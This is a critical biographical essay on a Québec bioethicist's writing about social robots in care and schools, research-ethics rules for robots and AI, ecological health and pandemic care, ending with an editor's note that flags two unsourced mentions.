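In their introduction to *La société robotisée*, Parizeau and Kash (2019) objected to loose claims that robots are autonomous, that they act, and that they will do everything in place of humans. They argued that anyone who makes such claims has to specify what they mean by "do" and "think". They borrowed Hannah Arendt's distinction between labour, work and action. Labour keeps the body alive and never ends, because people eat the bread they bake and have to bake more. Work produces lasting things, such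 as a table or a temple. Action is what people do together to begin something new. A factory robot can take over labour, but the editors thought work and action remain human, because both come from people's knowledge that they will die and their wish to leave something behind.

The distinctions are useful, but the conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. A program's proof of a theorem is as durable as a mathematician's, and the editors could only answer that the program did not fear death. Arendt's terms are more useful for asking what people lose when a machine takes over a task, which is closer to the subject of Parizeau's own chapter.

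### From the factory to the nursing home

Parizeau opened the chapter with a scene at Montréal's airport, where she spent more than an hour watching a small humanoid robot with a screen in its chest. It called out "bonjour" to passers-by, made small talk, and showed them photographs of dishes from the restaurant behind it. About a dozen people stopped, mostly men, along with two families. They left within two or three minutes, once they realised it was an advertisement, and nobody went to the restaurant. When a small child felt the robot's head with both hands, it answered in a much less friendly voice that its head was fragile.

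Parizeau saw the scene as a small example of a vast social experiment, in which robots have been released into society and workers, patients, pupils and customers serve as guinea pigs. The airport was a mild case because travellers could ignore the robot, and most did. She worried most about people who cannot walk away so easily, such as nursing home residents and children in classrooms.

Robots had spread more slowly through factories, where managers could calculate their advantages. In rich countries they cost less than workers, and they are precise and can do dangerous jobs in foundries and paint shops. They do best when the work is already split into small, repetitive tasks. Parizeau reported that annual sales of industrial robots rose from 97,000 in 2004 to 387,000 in 2017. South Korea had 710 robots for every 10,000 employees, compared with an average of 106 in Europe.

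She was concerned about both lost jobs and the workers who remain. The philosopher Günther Anders thought that people who work beside perfect machines come to feel obsolete and try to imitate them. He called the reshaping of workers' bodies and minds to suit the machine "human engineering", and believed that it deprived people of their freedom. Parizeau asked whether social robots, built to interact with people, might reshape human relationships in the same way. She compared this to the way automated telephone services have taught callers to give minimal answers.

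But Anders published this in 1956, well before robots spread through car factories. The sales figures show only that there are many more robots, and Parizeau cited no study showing that the people who work beside them have become more robotic. She mostly put the point as a question, and her evidence supported little more than that.

Her survey of social robots covered hospitals, schools, homes and people's intimate lives. Japanese hospitals were testing robots that lift patients, and trials in Germany and Britain used robots to watch over old people. In Japanese primary schools, humanoid robots repeated foreign words to pupils without tiring. Some children believed whatever the robot told them, or thought it had feelings. Robot vacuum cleaners with cameras and an internet connection could record a family's habits. Parizeau described the robot dog Aibo as a companion for old people that had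 become a children's toy. Sony launched the first Aibo in 1999 as home entertainment, so she had the order wrong, but she was right that the same robot can easily move between the two uses.

Most of these are places where people look after each other, so Parizeau turned to the ethics of care. The American political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work competently, and the recipient's response. A robot may be able to do some of the work competently, but it is much harder to see how it could take responsibility.

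Parizeau thought that rich countries were bringing in robots as a technical answer to a social problem. Women used to look after their parents and parents-in-law without pay. Many now have jobs elsewhere, and care has become a job too, usually done by women for low pay and little respect. She argued that societies could raise the standing of this work but instead treat it as a series of tasks that engineers can program, as they did with factory work. She saw the same habit in education, where robots and tablets offered a quick answer to the harder questions of what children should learn and who should teach them.

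This is more convincing as a diagnosis than as a remedy. About 28 per cent of Japan's population is over 65, and better wages would attract carers but not increase the number of young people. Machines can also do some tasks with little loss. A robot that lifts patients can protect nurses from back injuries and leave more time to talk. Félix Pageau, a geriatrician who wrote another chapter in the book, accepted robots as tools that reduce the workload of staff but rejected them as carers. Parizeau's argument is compatible with that distinction, though she did not make it as clearly.

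### Five questions for a robot seal

Parizeau and Kash raised many questions in their introduction, and in her chapter Parizeau reduced the ethical ones to five. What is the robot useful for, and to whom? Is it real social progress or a gadget? What are the purposes and limits of people's interaction with it? How can society protect vulnerable groups, and people in general, from interactions they neither asked for nor agreed to? And how can people use robots without devaluing human relationships and treating each other as machines?

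She did not work through a case using these questions, but one of her examples, the robot seal Paro, illustrates them well. Suppose a nursing home buys a Paro for a woman with dementia who gets restless in the afternoons. If it calms her, it is useful both to her and to the home, which may need fewer staff when the residents are quiet. Her interests and the home's may differ.

Parizeau gave the hearing aid as an example of real progress, because it lets an old person hear clearly and reconnect with others. By that standard, Paro does well if the woman chats about the seal with her neighbours, and badly if she strokes it alone in her room. Monique Lanoix, a philosopher who wrote the book's chapter on Paro, feared the second outcome. She thought the seal offered a semblance of attachment and could leave carers to look after only the residents' bodily needs. A sensible limit might be half an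 hour with a carer present.

Consent is harder, because the woman may not know that the seal is a machine. Parizeau's early work on psychiatric trials suggests that a relative should decide, but that staff should still seek the woman's assent and put the seal away if she pushes it away. On the last question, the seal helps human relationships if carers spend the time it saves with residents, but replaces them if the home uses the saving to cut a post.

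The questions set out conditions that the home can check, with no overall judgment for or against Paro. This is probably more useful than a verdict on robot seals in general.

### Medical research as a model

Parizeau also wanted rules requiring independent research on social robots before companies could sell them for use with the public. Researchers would have to show that the robots did not harm relationships and were useful for therapy, care or education, and would also assess their effects on society and the environment. She modelled these rules on those that ethicists had developed for medical research since the 1970s. She considered Canada's rules on consent, privacy, fairness and committee review a minimum for research on robots.

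This is a little surprising, because in 1999 she complained that an earlier version of these rules encouraged mere compliance. In her proposal, she partly avoids that problem by asking whether a robot is useful at all, a question she had seen research ethics committees leave aside.

The comparison with medicine is weakest on consent. A patient can refuse a trial drug without affecting the person in the next bed, but a robot in a classroom affects everyone in it. If one pupil's parents refuse, the school has to remove either the robot or the child. Strict individual consent would give every family a veto. Otherwise a group such as a parents' meeting or a residents' council has to decide, and it has to protect the people it outvotes. Parizeau wanted to protect people from interactions they had not agreed to, but she did not say how a group should agree.

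"Experiment" is also partly a metaphor. Researchers run a trial to learn something, so they write a protocol and compare results. The airport restaurant wanted to sell dinners, and perhaps only Parizeau recorded what happened. In one way this strengthens her complaint, since in 1986 she had made sound method a moral condition of any trial. But in this loose sense every new product is an experiment, including the telephone, and no society can demand a trial for each. Her emphasis on children and on sick or old people suggests that trials could reasonably start with products for those groups.

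Her proposal is closer to the approval of new drugs, where a company has to provide evidence before it can sell. Such evidence would be harder to gather for robots. Researchers can count heart attacks within a few years, but damage to a child's ability to form attachments might take fifteen years to show, and by then the robot would be obsolete. Parizeau noted that the school experiments had not yet shown the robots' real effects on learning. Small trials with volunteers, followed by monitoring after the product is on sale, seem more realistic than proof of harmlessness in advance.

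She suggested extending such rules to artificial intelligence and digital technology more broadly. This now looks like the more urgent part of her proposal, because chatbots have reached far more people than humanoid robots have. A lonely person can also talk to a chatbot at home, with no school or hospital to ask the five questions.

### The Paris workshop

Parizeau returned to the idea of a social experiment at a workshop in Paris on 28 October 2019, the day before an international forum on AI. According to the programme, EUR ArTeC's *Repenser les enjeux culturels et éthiques en matière d'Intelligence Artificielle* (2019), she organised it with the philosopher Vanessa Nurock, the roboticist Raja Chatila and Véronique Guèvremont, a lawyer at Laval. In her talk, she analysed the ethics and politics of digital biometrics, the use of bodily traits such as faces or fingerprints to identify people,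 and how it assigns them an identity. Other speakers discussed autonomous weapons, gender bias and AI's effect on culture, a subject the organisers thought the debate had neglected.

The organisers wanted people to question, criticise and choose the social and cultural course of AI rather than leave it to a "Darwinian" experiment. The passage is unsigned, so any of the four could have written it, although Parizeau had used almost the same words about robots.

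The comparison with Darwin adds to her chapter because in natural selection, the variants that spread are the ones that survive, whether or not anyone would have chosen them. Facial recognition shows how this can go wrong with technology. Passers-by do not buy the cameras, so those who object cannot reduce the maker's sales by shopping elsewhere. But the organisers did not specify who should choose, and a government choosing for everyone may well choose more cameras.

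### Ecological health

Josée Anne Gagnon, a paediatrician in Québec City, also contributed to the book on robots, asking whether humanoid robots could help autistic children. She and Parizeau had been discussing medicine since 2013, and in 2021 they published *De la médecine technicienne à la santé écologique* ("From technical medicine to ecological health"). Haidar (2023) set out their argument in detail in *Compte rendu de De la médecine technicienne à la santé écologique*.

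Parizeau and Gagnon began with the relationship between doctor and patient. Doctors used to decide for their patients, and later the two became more equal. They thought a third relationship had now developed, between a patient who has become an expert through the internet and a doctor who works like a technician. Such a doctor follows protocols and algorithms without questioning them, sometimes from inexperience or fear of a lawsuit. This can lead to unnecessary tests and expensive treatments that do the patient little good. Parizeau and Gagnon also doubted that many vulnerable patients could live up to the ideal of the expert patient. They wrote that few people would want to decide everything while lying ill and distressed in a hospital bed.

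That last point is close to the psychiatrists' argument that Parizeau had rejected in 1986. Her earlier and later positions are compatible, because even in 1986 she accepted that patients could let the doctor decide. But she had moved from defending patients' autonomy against doctors to worrying that medicine could rely too heavily on it.

Parizeau and her co-authors proposed "ecological health" as an alternative, which treats a person's health as dependent on other people, on culture and on the natural environment, and takes future generations into account. It requires clean air and water, uncontaminated soil, healthy food and some nature in cities. Parizeau had already worked on water, and in 2017 she had a project on it with François Anctil, a water engineer at Laval. Ecological health also draws on the principles of resilience, frugality and justice from COMEST's work on climate ethics.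 Frugality means keeping consumption within what ecosystems can renew, and choosing technology collectively to suit people's needs.

Much of the book consists of clinical stories about subjects such as euthanasia, premature babies and video game addiction. The authors proposed practical changes, including more respite homes for families with a seriously ill or disabled child, more palliative care homes, and a bus that brings dialysis to patients. They also wanted more doctors to make home visits, which a service in the Québec town of Jonquière has offered since 1982.

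These proposals are sensible, but most do not need a theory of ecological health. The theory would matter more where its principles conflict. For example, justice towards the sick favours dialysis, but dialysis conflicts with frugality because it uses a lot of water and disposable plastic. The authors answered that frugality should simplify desires and not sacrifice needs. This protects dialysis, but doctors would still have to decide whether one more scan is a need. The authors' wish to stop treating social problems as medical ones is also in some tension with their very broad idea of health, which extends to more democratic politics.

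Haidar praised the book's nuanced analysis, coherent argument and wide range of literature, and did not raise these problems. She saw the book as a return to the ecological bioethics of Van Rensselaer Potter, whom she called the field's founder. Her only real reservation was that the basic conditions of health should also include safe housing and peace.

### The pandemic and after

Parizeau treated COVID-19 as another case of people taking part in an experiment without their consent. Nurock and Parizeau (2022) collected seven essays on care during the pandemic in *Le care au coeur de la pandémie*, published on 23 February 2022 (Université Côte d'Azur, 2022). In her own essay, Parizeau used the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who argued that technology has become a system that grows by its own momentum and pushes aside non-technical activities.

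Her main example was long-term care homes, whose residents made up about three quarters of Canada's COVID deaths in the first wave. Health managers knew that the virus could spread there. She wrote that "there is no algorithm of vulnerability" and argued that the managers had not prepared because they counted beds, procedures and costs, but not a glass of water brought to a patient or a conversation between carers.

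She also criticised universities for moving courses online and keeping them there, an experiment that neither professors nor students had consented to. This objection was weak in March 2020, because there was no time to ask and the alternative was often no teaching at all. It was much stronger once most younger pupils were back in their classrooms and some universities still planned to stay online until the end of 2021.

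Parizeau relied mostly on literature from May to November 2020, before vaccination campaigns began, which probably made technology look worse than it would have a year later. Vaccines are as much a technology as anything Ellul described, and they protected the people she was most worried about. Her essay also contains some evidence against Ellul's pessimism, since Canada's provinces raised care workers' pay, created permanent posts and trained recruits. In 2019 she had complained that societies preferred robots to valuing care in this way.

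A 2022 Québec framework for teaching the ethics of AI lists Parizeau among its experts, but the listing does not show what she contributed. The book on the pandemic lists her as a full professor at Laval, as did ScholarLink in June 2026, but automated profiles often still list people who have retired. A limited search found no Laval page that shows whether she is still a full professor, retired or emerita. It also found no publication or statement by her after the 2023 conference abstract on biodiversity, so it is unclear what she thinks of the AI systems that have appeared since.

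<!-- Note to the editor: no page supplied for this section covers the 2017 water project with François Anctil or the 2022 Québec framework. Both mentions rest on the brief alone and need a source before publication. -->
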